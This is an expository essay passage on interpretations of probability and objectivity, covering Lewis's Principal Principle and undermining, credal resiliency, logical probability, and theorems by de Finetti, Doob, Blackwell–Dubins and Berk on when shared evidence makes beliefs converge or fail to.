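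I doubt the second step of this, and so might the people in Sumpter's own story. A daughter goes through her father's old notebooks and finds that the team scores slightly less often just after a goal (9.55% of shots, compared with 10.05%). Nobody in the family had believed this, though the evidence had been in the notebooks for years. Because the count could prove the whole family wrong, it is more than a rival model. The first step does not fit every case either, because under standard quantum mechanics the chance that an atom decays this year is neither 0 nor 1 when the year begins.

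Sumpter would probably reply that the father was already making choices when he wrote down goals and misses but not, say, distances. People test such choices against each other and against a world they share, and Sumpter thinks that is all the objectivity anyone needs. But the choice of what to count determines only which fact the family finds, not what the count will be.

### Chance as a guide to credence

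In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the American philosopher David Lewis accepted that credences exist and argued that chances do too. His first premise is that science needs chances. When physicists say that any tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, they are not describing anyone's opinion. They are not describing a frequency either, because a series of fair coin tosses can produce any share of heads. His second premise is that people have firm views about how knowing a chance should affect credence, so the concept is clear enough to use.

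Lewis uses a questionnaire to bring out these views. Suppose you are sure that a coin to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads. Your credence in heads should then be 50%. Now suppose you learn that the coin's weight is off-centre, that 86 of its last 100 tosses landed heads, and that copies of it have landed heads about 90% of the time in thousands of tosses. If you are somehow still sure that the chance is 50%, your credence should still be 50%. This evidence is relevant to the next toss only because it is relevant to the chance, which you are already sure about.

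Lewis grants that staying sure may be unreasonable, and hardly anybody would stay sure. Someone might have a credence of one in a million that the chance of heads is 80%, and otherwise be confident that it is 50%. A run with 86 heads in 100 tosses is nearly a trillion times more probable if the chance is 80% than if it is 50%. After seeing it, this person should favour 80% by nearly a million to one.

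Lewis's general rule is the *Principal Principle*:

C(A | XE) = x

Here A is a statement such as "the coin lands heads", X is the statement that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any admissible evidence. C is a reasonable initial credence, meaning one held before any evidence. So anyone who knows that the chance of A is x, and whose other evidence is all admissible, should have a credence of x in A. People who are unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%, so their credence in heads should be 62%.

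Evidence is *admissible* if it affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about that outcome's chance. Lewis gives no full definition, but he counts two kinds of information as admissible: what has happened up to the time in question, and how chances depend on what has happened. A witness's report of how a coin landed is inadmissible.

In a subtler case, you enter a labyrinth at 11:00, toss a coin at every fork, and have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 you have strayed and the chance is 26%. By 11:45 it has risen to 78%, and when you arrive at 11:49 it becomes 100% and stays there. At 11:00, the news that your chance will be 26% at 11:30 would be inadmissible because it reveals that you will have bad luck.

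Newtonian mechanics suggests that a coin toss is not a matter of chance. Lewis thinks it may be, because air resistance depends partly on chance events among molecules, but anyone who disagrees can use a radioactive atom as the example instead.

### Chance as objectified credence

The Principal Principle has a striking consequence:

P(A) = C(A | HT)

Lewis calls chance *objectified* credence because if you start with any reasonable credence and condition on the complete history of the world up to some time, along with the complete truth about how chances depend on history, your credence in A will equal the chance of A at that time.

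The term comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 1965 described a more general procedure. You choose a level of detail, find out the truth at that level, and update your credence on it. If a coin starts heads up, the procedure gives a credence in heads of 1/2, 0.508, or nearly 0 or 1, depending on how much of the toss you take into account. Jeffrey let the level of detail vary, while Lewis fixes it to include everything up to now and nothing later.

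This position comes closest to the modelling standard's rule, because it lets evidence turn a credence into a chance. But "enough evidence" here means the entire history of the world and the full truth about how chance works, which no engineer will ever have. The formula also doesn't explain chance in terms of anything simpler, because T is already a theory about chances, and Lewis thought it would probably be impossible to say which theory is true of a world without mentioning chance.

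### Undermining

Lewis also hoped that all facts depend on which particular events happen, where and when. On this view, often called Humean after David Hume, chances depend on the overall pattern of events, including future ones. This view conflicts with the Principal Principle.

The problem arises even in a world of only four coin tosses, where the chance of heads is the share of heads among all four. The first two tosses have given one head and one tail. If the chance of heads is 1/2, the chance that the last two both land heads is 1/4, and anyone who knows this should have a credence of 1/4 in that result. But if both did land heads, three of the four tosses would be heads, and the chance of heads would be 3/4. Anyone who knows that the chance is 1/2 can therefore rule the result out, and should have a credence of 0 in it. Philosophers call such a future *undermining*, because it has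 some chance of happening, but the present chances would be different if it did.

By 1994 Michael Thau, Ned Hall and Lewis had found a repair, as Ismael (2008), in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug*, explains. The new principle is

C(A | HT) = P(A | T)

The right side is now the chance of A given that the theory of chance is true. In the small world, the theory implies that exactly one of the last two tosses lands heads. Given that, the chance of two heads is 0, and so is the credence. In a large world the correction is tiny. If a million tosses remain and the theory implies that exactly half of them land heads, the credence in heads on the next two is 0.24999975 instead of 0.25. Lewis accepted the new principle but thought the old one expressed what people mean by chance. He therefore had to concede that a Humean world contains only something very close to chance.

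Ismael thinks there was no need to concede this. In her view the mistake is to treat the theory of chance as something the agent already knows. After two tosses nobody can know that the chance is 1/2, because it depends on two tosses that have not happened. All anyone can do is divide their credence between the possible theories and average the chances those theories give:

Cr(A) = Σ a(T) · P_T(A)

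Here a(T) is the agent's credence in theory T, and P_T(A) is the chance of A if T is correct. In the small world the chance could turn out to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. Suppose an observer gives these theories credences of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The credence in two more heads is then

2/7 · 1/16 + 3/7 · 1/4 + 2/7 · 9/16 = 2/7

This equals the observer's credence that the chance is 3/4, as it should, because the chance would be 3/4 exactly if two more heads came up. That removes the contradiction, though it would return for an observer who was certain that the chance is 1/2. Ismael replies that past evidence never justifies such certainty. So if chances depend on the future, a credence can equal the chance, but nobody can be sure that it does.

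### Projections and patterns

Even if the principle is consistent, it is unclear why people's beliefs should follow a quantity when the main thing they know about it is that their beliefs should follow it. Spohn, in *Chance and Necessity*, answers that chance is a projection of credence. The chances are the credences an observer would end up with after learning every result of rerunning the whole world infinitely many times, except in sequences whose total probability is zero. On this view, people should follow the chances because those are the credences they would have if they were much better informed.

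This description is weak because it already relies on chance, since the reruns must all have the same chances as the actual world. Spohn accepts this, because he uses the reruns to explain how people can reason about chances and does not claim that chances consist of them.

In *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, Hoefer (2007) holds that chances depend on patterns in actual events. Lewis's later theory ties them to the best overall system of natural laws, so there are no chances if that system is deterministic. Hoefer thinks this is disastrous, because lotteries and card games plainly have objective probabilities whatever the laws are, and perhaps even his catching the 9:37 train does. He also denies that a chance becomes 0 or 1 once the event is over. In his example, a fair coin he tossed yesterday landed tails, but the chance of heads was and still is 1/2. Someone who has not heard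 the result can sensibly bet on either side at even odds, as long as Hoefer does not choose the side.

This makes the 50.8% same-side share a good candidate for a real chance. But every toss belongs to several collections with different shares, and we still have to determine which share is that toss's chance.

### Credences that resist change

*Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) describes what the philosopher of science Karl Popper, in 1958, called the paradox of ideal evidence. You have never seen a certain penny tossed, and your credence that a future toss lands heads is 1/2. Then you learn that in a million tosses it landed heads 500,000 times, give or take 20. Your credence is still 1/2. Popper argued that a subjectivist therefore has to say the million tosses were irrelevant, which he considered absurd.

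The American statistician Jimmie Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox. The million tosses leave your credence in heads on the next toss unchanged, but they should change your credence in two heads in a row. Afterwards it should be 1/4, as long as you can rule out oddities such as a coin that tends to alternate. Beforehand it should not be 1/4, because someone who gives 1/4 to two heads, 1/8 to three and so on is treating the tosses as unrelated and would never learn from them. The person in de Finetti's example, who had a credence of 1/3 in two heads, can learn. If they started out thinking every long-run share of heads equally likely, their credence in two heads after a million evenly split tosses would be 0.25000025.

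Popper's reply did not address this. He said that statistical effects in physics have nothing to do with what anybody knows, and he reprinted the paradox in 1959. Stigler attributes the paradox to a mathematical misunderstanding, since Popper treated a subjectivist's opinion as one number when it is a whole distribution. That seems right about the penny, but it does not answer Popper's complaint about physics, which is a good reason to want chances that don't depend on belief.

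Jeffrey and the philosopher Brian Skyrms had both answered the puzzle by looking at how a credence responds to new information. In *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, Skyrms (1977) used *resiliency* for the degree to which a probability resists change under new information. A simple way to measure it is to list some possible pieces of evidence, find the one that would change the credence most, and subtract that change from 1. If the list contains only the result of the next toss, the credence of someone who has never seen the penny tossed has a resiliency of about 0.83, because it would move from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3. After the million tosses, the resiliency is 0.9999995.

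This suggests an argument that does not assume chances exist apart from credences. A chance is special because nothing you could find out beforehand would change it. A credence can have this property to a greater or lesser degree, so it is objective to that degree. Jeffrey, quoted by Spohn, wrote that "chances are simply projections of robust features of judgmental probabilities".

The measure is useful even for people who reject the argument. EA Forum's *credal resilience* points out that if your credence has low resiliency, further information is usually worth more to you because it is more likely to change your mind.

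But a credence can be resilient for bad reasons. Lewis's stubborn believer, who is still sure that the chance of heads is 50% after 86 heads in 100 tosses, has a resiliency of 1 against any further record of tosses. Resiliency also depends on which kinds of evidence it is tested against. If a person who has seen a million tosses also sees which side faces up before the next toss, their credence in heads can change to 0.508, and the resiliency falls to about 0.992.

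One reply is to measure how stable a probability stays when the conditions of the experiment vary, rather than how firmly somebody believes it. *The Double Life of Probability* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2017) develops this into a theory of chance and shows that the most resilient chances obey certain rules. One is that a present chance must equal the weighted average of the possible later chances. In Lewis's labyrinth, if by 11:30 you are equally likely to be at a point where your chance of reaching the center by noon is 26% or at one where it is 58%, your chance at 11:00 must be 42%. Because this resiliency belongs to the labyrinth or the atom and not to anyone's belief, the stubborn believer is no longer a problem, but the argument has turned back into a theory of chance.

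### Probabilities that depend on the evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes, and later Carnap, thought of probability as a relation between statements, like logical implication but weaker. The philosopher Henry Kyburg took a similar view. What follows from a set of premises does not depend on who accepts them, so if support comes in degrees, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis should not depend on who is assessing it either. On this argument, a hypothesis has a correct probability given each body of evidence, which differs between people who know different things but does not depend on personal preference.

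Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, gives a rule for finding an event's probability. You list the classes that contain the event and for which you have statistics. If two classes have different figures and one lies wholly inside the other, you use the figure for the inner class. Coins land heads in 50.0% of all tosses but in 50.8% of tosses that start heads up, so a coin that starts heads up has a 0.508 probability of landing heads. The rule settles the choice that looked arbitrary in the coin study, and anybody with the same information can follow it.

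Kyburg thinks the rule also covers events that seem unique, such as his friend Sam being at home this evening. Nobody can repeat this evening, but someone who has known Sam for years has a rough idea of how often he goes to the cinema on a weeknight.

Sometimes neither class lies inside the other. Suppose one figure is for tosses by a particular volunteer, another is for tosses of a particular kind of coin, and nobody has counted this volunteer's tosses of this kind of coin. The simple rule then gives no probability. Kyburg therefore allows intervals, so that every statement has a probability, though sometimes it is only "between 0 and 1". An interval that wide reflects the lack of evidence, but it doesn't help someone decide how to bet.

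The intervals allow another answer to Popper. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, uses Kyburg's proposal that the narrower the interval, the greater the weight of evidence. Before anyone has tossed the penny, and without statistics on similar coins, the interval for heads is 0 to 1. After a million tosses it is perhaps 0.499 to 0.501, so the evidence has changed the probability.

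Carnap wanted an exact number in every case, so he gave each sentence of a formal language a starting weight. Critics object that there are many ways to assign the weights and that appeals to symmetry conflict, as they did over the thick coin that might land on its edge. Franklin replies in *Resurrecting Logical Probability* that starting weights are often so vague or slight that disagreement about them hardly matters, that logic can tell some unreasonable weights from reasonable ones, and that real people who disagree usually have different background information. The last reply is plausible for doctors or engineers, who rarely know exactly the same things, but it does not address two people who share all their information and still choose different weights.

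An objective calculation of a degree of belief can have a subjective input. Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (2013), in *Generating New Beliefs From Old*, study methods by which a computer can calculate degrees of belief from a database of facts. A birdwatcher knows that about 70% of red birds in an area are cardinals, as are about 10% of birds that aren't red. She glimpses a bird and is 80% sure that it was red. Her credence that it is a cardinal should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.58. Everyone who starts from the same figures should get the same answer, but the 80% is her own judgement of a glimpse.

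### Which senses each position allows

The positions differ most over whether a credence has anything to match.

| Position | Settled | Matched | Agreed | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey and de Finetti | Yes, once the outcome is known | Only with a frequency | Yes, if their starting credences allow it | Yes |
| Sumpter | Yes | No, because the distance is undefined | Yes, and this is the main sense | Until someone rebuilds the model |
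| Lewis | Yes, and the chance becomes 0 or 1 | Yes, and this is the main sense | Yes, given the same history and theory of chance | Against admissible evidence |
| Spohn | Yes | Almost certainly, after endless reruns | Yes, after the same reruns | Yes, after the same reruns |
| Hoefer | Yes, but the chance stays the same | Yes, with a pattern of events | Yes, if people choose the same pattern | Against admissible evidence |
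| Jeffrey and Skyrms | Yes, as the extreme case | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes, and this is the main sense |
| Keynes, Carnap and Kyburg | When the evidence implies the answer | When the evidence includes good statistics | Yes, as soon as people share the evidence | Not guaranteed |

The last row fits the standard's rule worst. If the evidence determines the probability, even someone with very little evidence has an objective probability. A million more observations change its value or precision, but it was already objective.

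### Why quantum physics has not decided the matter

A radium atom is the best candidate for something with a chance of its own, but physicists who agree on its decay rate can disagree about what the rate describes. In Bohmian mechanics, particles have exact positions and move deterministically, so the probabilities reflect ignorance. In QBism, which applies de Finetti's view to quantum theory, they are an agent's personal degrees of belief about their own future experiences, and even a probability of 1 expresses only complete confidence. *Quantum Probabilities Are Objective Degrees of Epistemic Justification* (Berghofer, 2024) defends QBists against the charge that they must think nobody else exists. It also denies that a 2012 theorem by Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph refutes QBism, because the theorem is aimed at views on which a quantum state represents incomplete knowledge of an underlying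 physical state, and QBism is not such a view. Berghofer finds it a more serious objection that if quantum theory describes only what agents do expect, and not what they should expect, a failed prediction counts against the agent and never against the theory. He proposes instead that quantum probabilities are the degree to which an agent's experience justifies an expectation, which is close to Carnap's view. The philosophers' dispute has carried over into physics, and counting more decays would not settle it, because a Bohmian, a QBist and a believer in chance would all expect the same count.

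## Proofs that shared evidence brings beliefs together

Mathematicians have proved several theorems about when people who start with different credences and see the same evidence must end up with nearly the same credences. People on every side of the dispute about chance can accept these theorems but will interpret them differently.

### When the order doesn't matter

The first of these theorems is de Finetti's result, published in 1937, about exchangeable credences, which ignore order. Suppose the video engineers write 1 for a call that connects and 0 for one that fails, and have exchangeable credences about records of every length. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one way to spread credence over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

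P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ)

Here k is the number of calls that connected out of n, θ is a possible long-run share of calls that connect, and F is the distribution of credence over those shares. The expression θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) is the probability of the exact record if each call connects independently with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over θ, weighted by F.

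To see why this works, imagine a million future calls, of which some unknown number will connect. If the engineers knew that number, say 700,000, they would consider every arrangement of the successes equally likely, because order makes no difference to them. The first few calls would then be like balls drawn without replacement from an urn in which 700,000 of the million balls are marked. The probability of drawing two marked balls is 0.4899998, almost exactly the 0.49 for two independent calls with a 70% chance each. With 100 balls, 70 of them marked, it would be 0.488. The engineers don't know the number, so they average over the possibilities, and the difference from independent calls disappears as the imagined run gets longer.

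If F treats every share as equally likely, the formula assigns a credence of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! to a record with k successes in n trials. That is 1/3 for two heads and 1/6 for heads then tails. These match the credences of the person in the last section who learned about a coin without believing it had an objective chance of landing heads.

The theorem needs credences about sequences of any length. Suppose you know that exactly one of two envelopes contains a cheque. Your credences are exchangeable, but finding a cheque in the first envelope would make you certain that the second is empty. These credences can't be an average over fixed frequencies, because such an average never makes a success less likely after another success.

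De Finetti, who denied that chances exist, thought θ was "metaphysical" and that people should state probabilities only for things they can observe. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) cites a result by the American mathematician Joseph Doob that makes this view easier to accept by showing that uncertainty about θ is equivalent to uncertainty about an endless run of future observations. An engineer who says θ is probably near 0.7 is predicting the share of calls that would connect in such a run.

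No evidence has come in yet, so the theorem by itself makes nothing objective in any of the four senses. Exchangeability is also the engineers' own judgement.

### Two observers and one log

Beta distributions are a convenient family of spreads. Someone whose credence has the form Beta(s, f) reasons as if they had already seen s successes and f failures, and estimates the success rate as s/(s + f). After k successes in n new observations, their credence becomes Beta(s + k, f + n − k).

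Suppose a pessimist starts with Beta(1, 9) and an optimist with Beta(9, 1). Before seeing any calls, the pessimist estimates that 10% connect and the optimist 90%. They then read the same log. The difference between their estimates is

(9 + k)/(10 + n) − (1 + k)/(10 + n) = 8/(10 + n)

The table is for a log in which 70% of the calls connected. Each observer gives 95% credence to the range in brackets.

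| Calls in the log | Pessimist's estimate | Optimist's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 (0.00 to 0.34) | 0.900 (0.66 to 1.00) | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.400 (0.20 to 0.62) | 0.800 (0.60 to 0.94) | 0.4 |
| 90 | 0.640 (0.54 to 0.73) | 0.720 (0.63 to 0.80) | 0.08 |
| 990 | 0.694 (0.67 to 0.72) | 0.702 (0.67 to 0.73) | 0.008 |

The pessimist's range widens at first, because the pessimist expected one success in ten calls and saw seven. After that both ranges narrow, but more slowly than the estimates approach each other. With a hundred times as many calls, the difference between the estimates is about a hundred times smaller, but each range is only about ten times narrower.

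The observers' estimates are now close, and their credences are stable, since one more call would move either estimate by less than a thousandth. But after 990 calls they still disagree about whether the long-run rate is above 0.698, with the pessimist's credence at about four in ten and the optimist's at about six in ten.

The number of successes, k, cancels out of the formula for the difference, so the two observers' estimates converge at the same rate whatever outcomes the log records. If faulty software left every failed call out of the log, the observers would see 990 successes in 990 calls. Their estimates would be 0.991 and 0.999, exactly as close together as with an accurate log of the same length, and both would be badly wrong.

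### Doob and convergence to the truth

In 1949 Doob proved a theorem about truth as well as agreement. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, states it with a full proof, since Doob's own justification was little more than an outline. Suppose that nature picks the true value of θ at random according to the observer's starting belief, and then produces independent observations with that value. Suppose also that different values of θ give the observations different probabilities, so that evidence can tell them apart. Then, with probability 1,

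E(θ | X₁, …, Xₙ) → θ

as n grows. The left side is the observer's estimate after n observations. The observer's credence also concentrates around the true value, so that any range around it, however narrow, eventually gets a credence close to 1.

The proof begins with the fact that an observer cannot expect their own estimate to drift in a particular direction. The pessimist has a credence of 0.1 that the first call will connect. If it does, the estimate rises to 2/11, and if it fails, the estimate falls to 1/11. The average of the two, weighted by 0.1 and 0.9, is 0.1 again. Mathematicians call such a sequence a *martingale*, and Doob had proved that a martingale that stays within fixed bounds converges with probability 1. The limit is the estimate the observer would make after seeing the whole infinite record. That record determines θ, because θ is the share of successes in it. Miller spends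 most of the proof showing that some mathematically well-behaved rule can recover θ from the record.

This means the engineers could learn the long-run connection rate with certainty only from an endless log. Their credence that the next call connects would then match that rate. OMG's standard classifies uncertainty about the rate as partially reducible, and by Doob's theorem the remaining part shrinks towards zero as the log grows.

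The weak point is the phrase "with probability 1", because the probability is the observer's own. Critics point out that somebody could start out certain that θ is 0.3. The theorem applies to this person, who is right if θ is 0.3 and will be wrong forever if it is anything else. Miller replies that this only shows the starting belief was badly chosen. If an observer spreads credence over every possible rate, the values for which the observer never reaches the truth form a set of total length zero. Miller still concedes that the theorem does not show whether any particular value is one of these exceptions.

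*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) suggests that Doob's guarantee may be all a Bayesian needs, while a frequentist "demands strictly more", wanting a method to work whatever the true value is. The reply to the critics seems good enough for the pessimist and the optimist, because their formulas lead to the true rate wherever it lies between 0 and 1. It is less convincing for models with infinitely many unknowns, where the set of exceptions can be very large.

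### Blackwell and Dubins on merging opinions

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked when two observers would come to agree about everything that could happen next. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes their answer in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, writing that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they have enough data in common.

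Let P and Q be the two observers' credences about the entire endless sequence. After n shared observations, the distance between them is

dₙ = sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

where *sup* means the largest difference for any event A. The event can be about the next observation or the whole future. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if Q gives a credence of zero to everything that P does, then dₙ goes to zero with probability 1 according to Q. If each observer also gives zero to everything the other does, both are certain that they will merge.

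*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that if observers agree on how the data depend on θ, their beliefs will converge as long as their starting beliefs about θ rule out the same possibilities. The pessimist and the optimist meet this condition because both allow every rate between 0 and 1.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, sketches a proof that uses the ratio between the probabilities that the two observers gave to the data so far. After ten calls, seven of which connected, the optimist had given the exact record 39 times the probability that the pessimist had. After 90 calls the ratio is about 450, and after 990 it is about 820. If 70% of calls go on connecting, it levels off near 880, so the optimist's starting belief will always have been the better guess. But once the ratio stops changing, the two observers must be giving further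 calls almost the same probabilities. The theorem's condition guarantees that the ratio has a finite limit above zero.

The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. QuantEcon simulated two observers much like these, with starting beliefs Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), and a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their estimates of the probability of heads differed by only 7/609, or about 0.011. The distance dₙ had fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, so their credences in some event still differed by 23 percentage points. For this coin, the distance falls on average like 5.85/√n, to 0.058 after 10,000 tosses.

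The condition can also hold in one direction only. In another of QuantEcon's examples, one observer is sure that the rate is below one half and the other thinks any rate is equally likely. The first is certain that they will merge. The second thinks there is an even chance that they never will, because the rate may be above one half and no evidence can raise the first observer's credence in that from zero. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a converse to the merging result in 1994, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that for yes/no sequences the condition is essentially necessary.

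Observers' beliefs can merge with each other without merging with the truth, as an example from QuantEcon shows. Suppose that calls connect independently with a probability of exactly 0.7, so the long-run share that connect is certain to be exactly 0.7. The pessimist and the optimist each spread their credence smoothly over all the rates, so both give zero credence to that exact share, before and after any finite number of calls. Their credence in this event therefore always differs from its true probability by 1. Their beliefs still merge with each other, and their credences about the next call still approach 0.7. An observer who started with even a small lump of credence on exactly 0.7, say one in a thousand, would merge with the truth about everything.

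Blackwell and Dubins's observers start with different beliefs and see the same data, whereas the economist Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem covers people who start with the same beliefs and see different data. If each knows the other's credence in an event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two credences must be equal. So the shared evidence can include another person's opinion, provided that both people start with the same beliefs. Neither theorem guarantees that the credence people agree on equals a chance or a frequency.

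### Weak merging and random sequences

Most forecasters care about the next few observations, not an endless future. Kalai and Lehrer used the term *weak merging* for when two observers' credences about the next observation become close. Economists use it to study repeated games, where players learn to predict each other. Blackwell and Dubins's *strong merging*, which covers the entire future, implies weak merging, but not the reverse. For example, if the true rate is exactly 0.7, the engineers' forecasts of the next call merge with the truth, but their forecasts of the whole future never do.

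In all these theorems merging happens "with probability 1", which leaves open which sequences it happens on. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) answer this for weak merging in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, using a definition of randomness for single sequences that Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1966. Each forecaster's probabilities imply statistical laws. Someone who gives every toss an independent probability of 1/2 is committed to a long-run share of heads of one half, and to no simple pattern that goes on forever. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* relative to a forecaster if it passes every test of these laws that a computer program could carry out. For the forecaster in this example, a sequence that alternates between heads and tails forever fails, and so does one with 70% heads in the long run.

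Huttegger and colleagues measure how far apart two forecasters are on the next observation with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the first forecaster gives success a probability of p and the second gives it q, the divergence is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when the forecasts are equal. The theorem says that a sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to a forecaster if and only if, for every sufficiently similar rival, the divergences from the forecaster to that rival have a finite sum over the whole sequence. If the sum is finite, the divergence must shrink to zero, so the forecasts merge. The theorem covers forecasters whose probabilities a computer can calculate and who give every finite record a probability above zero. A rival is sufficiently similar if the advantage the forecaster expects over it stays below a fixed limit, however long the record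 gets. The advantage is the logarithm of the ratio between the forecaster's probability for the record and the rival's.

The pessimist and the optimist are sufficiently similar in this sense. Their forecasts differ by 8/(10 + n), so if the share of successes in the log stays steady, the divergence shrinks roughly as 1/n² and the total is finite. Two people who are certain of different rates, say 0.30 and 0.75, have the same divergence at every step, so their total grows without limit.

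The result makes precise the sense in which convergence holds from the believer's own point of view. Merging with all similar rivals is guaranteed on exactly those sequences that look typical to the forecaster. If the world breaks a law that the forecaster takes for granted, the total is infinite for at least one similar rival. Huttegger and colleagues call agreement between people "arguably, our best available proxy for objectivity". It is a reasonable proxy if people began with very different assumptions and still came to agree. The theorem covers only forecasters who are close to begin with, so their agreement may owe as much to their shared assumptions as to the evidence.

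### How much data is enough?

These theorems don't include a rule for when to stop collecting data. In 1963 the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman, together with Savage, proposed a principle that does, called *stable estimation*. It gives the conditions under which an observer can replace their actual starting belief, which may be vague and hard to write down, with a flat one that treats all values as equally likely.

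Let w be the belief that somebody with a flat start would have after seeing the data, and choose a range of values that the data strongly favour. There are three conditions:

1. In w, the credence outside the range is at most α times the credence inside it.
2. Inside the range, the density of the actual starting belief varies by a factor of at most 1 + β.
3. The starting density is nowhere more than K times its lowest value inside the range.

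Then, at every value in the range, the density of the observer's final belief lies between

w / ((1 + β)(1 + Kα)) and (1 + α)(1 + β) w

If α, β and Kα are all small, the final belief is almost the same as w.

In the log of 990 calls, 693 succeeded. A flat start then puts about 99.7% of the final credence between 0.656 and 0.744, so α is about 0.003. A colleague might start with Beta(2, 2), which slightly favours rates near one half. That starting density varies by a factor of about 1.18 across this range, and its highest value anywhere is at most about 1.3 times its lowest value in the range. Within the range, the colleague's final density is therefore between 0.84 and 1.19 times the density from a flat start. With 10,000 calls and the same share of successes, the range is narrower, so the two densities are within about 6% of each other.

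The pessimist does not meet the conditions because the density of Beta(1, 9) is more than ten times as high at 0.656 as at 0.744. The principle therefore gives no useful guarantee after 990 calls, even though the pessimist's estimate is within 0.006 of the estimate from the flat prior. A starting belief can have little effect on the estimate and still affect the credences around it. Someone who started with nonzero credence in one exact value, such as a connection rate of exactly 0.7, would not meet the conditions either.

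The principle gives agreement and stability after a finite amount of data, and people can check its conditions against the data they have. It doesn't require an exact starting belief, which hardly anyone has. In a 1959 lecture that opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), Savage remarked that people could in principle work out their own credences about the velocity of neon light in beer, but that nobody could do so very precisely or expect others to agree. After an experiment, their beliefs may be much more precise and much closer together.

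Savage thought this convergence was the source of whatever objectivity people have in practice. He added that it is not uniform, so no fixed amount of evidence brings every possible opinion into line. Someone who started with Beta(1, 999) would still estimate after the 990 calls that only 35% of calls connect. The British statistician Ronald Fisher had argued that if large samples make starting beliefs unimportant, it should be possible to draw conclusions from the data alone. Savage disagreed, because people can learn from data how to change their opinions, but not which opinion to have.

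In the same lecture, Savage questions an assumption behind every theorem in this section, that the observers agree on how probable the data are for each value of the unknown. He said that these shared probabilities "are not really objective" and are themselves opinions. His example is 15 measurements that everyone supposes follow a bell curve. If the largest is as far above the second largest as the second largest is above the smallest, everyone will start talking about a faulty reading, so nobody can have fully believed in the bell curve to begin with. Similarly, if all 297 failures among the engineers' 990 calls came in a row on one evening, the Beta formula would still give the pessimist and the optimist estimates of 0.694 and 0.702. Both would do better to stop treating the order as irrelevant and find out what happened that evening.

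## Proofs that more evidence can fail to settle a probability

The theorems about merging beliefs assume that neither observer rules out the truth in advance and that both agree on how probable the data are for each value of the unknown. If either assumption fails, an observer can collect evidence forever and become certain of something false, and two observers can become certain of different things.

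### Possibilities with zero credence

Bayes' rule for learning from evidence is

new credence in H = old credence in H × (probability of the evidence if H is true) / (overall probability of the evidence)

A credence of zero stays at zero after updating, so the observer in the last section who ruled out rates above one half could never learn that the true rate was that high. If the true rate were 0.7, that observer would become confident that it was just below one half, the nearest value they had allowed.

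The obvious advice, to give every possibility some credence, works for trials with a fixed number of possible outcomes, such as calls or dice. The American statistician David Freedman proved in 1963 that an observer's credence is then sure to concentrate around the true probabilities as the trials continue, if every range around them, however narrow, started with some credence. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) presents this as the good news for Bayesians. The result applies to both the pessimist and the optimist of the last section.

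No one can follow this advice for infinite sequences, because there are too many to give each one some credence. Someone who thinks calls connect independently with a probability of exactly 1/2 gives some credence to every finite record, but none to the log alternating between success and failure for ever. After a million calls that alternate perfectly, that credence is still zero, and they give the next call the same probability of 1/2. If they had started with a credence of one in a billion in endless alternation, it would have become an even bet after about 30 calls. An observer can set aside a little credence for that pattern and for every other pattern on an endless list, but some sequences will always be left with none.

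### The least bad wrong answer

Suppose an engineer believes that a line is either good, in which case 90% of calls connect, or bad, in which case 10% do. In fact 60% connect. After 100 calls with 60 successes, the odds that the line is good have risen by a factor of 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion. The engineer is now practically certain that it is good and gives the next call a 90% chance of connecting, although only 60% of the calls so far have connected. This credence is stable, and anyone who shares the engineer's assumptions will agree with it.

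Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. If the truth is not among the possibilities an observer allows, their credence concentrates on whichever allowed possibilities are closest to the truth. The closest possibilities are those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between forecasts in the last section. The divergence from the true rate of 0.6 is 0.31 for a rate of 0.9 and 0.75 for a rate of 0.1, so the observer's credence concentrates on the good line.

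Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, mention that in such theorems the credence may not converge at all. This can happen when two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose an observer allows only 0.3 and 0.7 for a coin's rate of heads, and the coin is fair. Starting from even odds, ten more heads than tails makes the odds about 4,800 to 1 in favor of 0.7, and ten more tails than heads makes them the same in favor of 0.3. Both situations keep recurring as the tosses continue, so the observer keeps moving from near certainty in one wrong rate to near certainty in the other.

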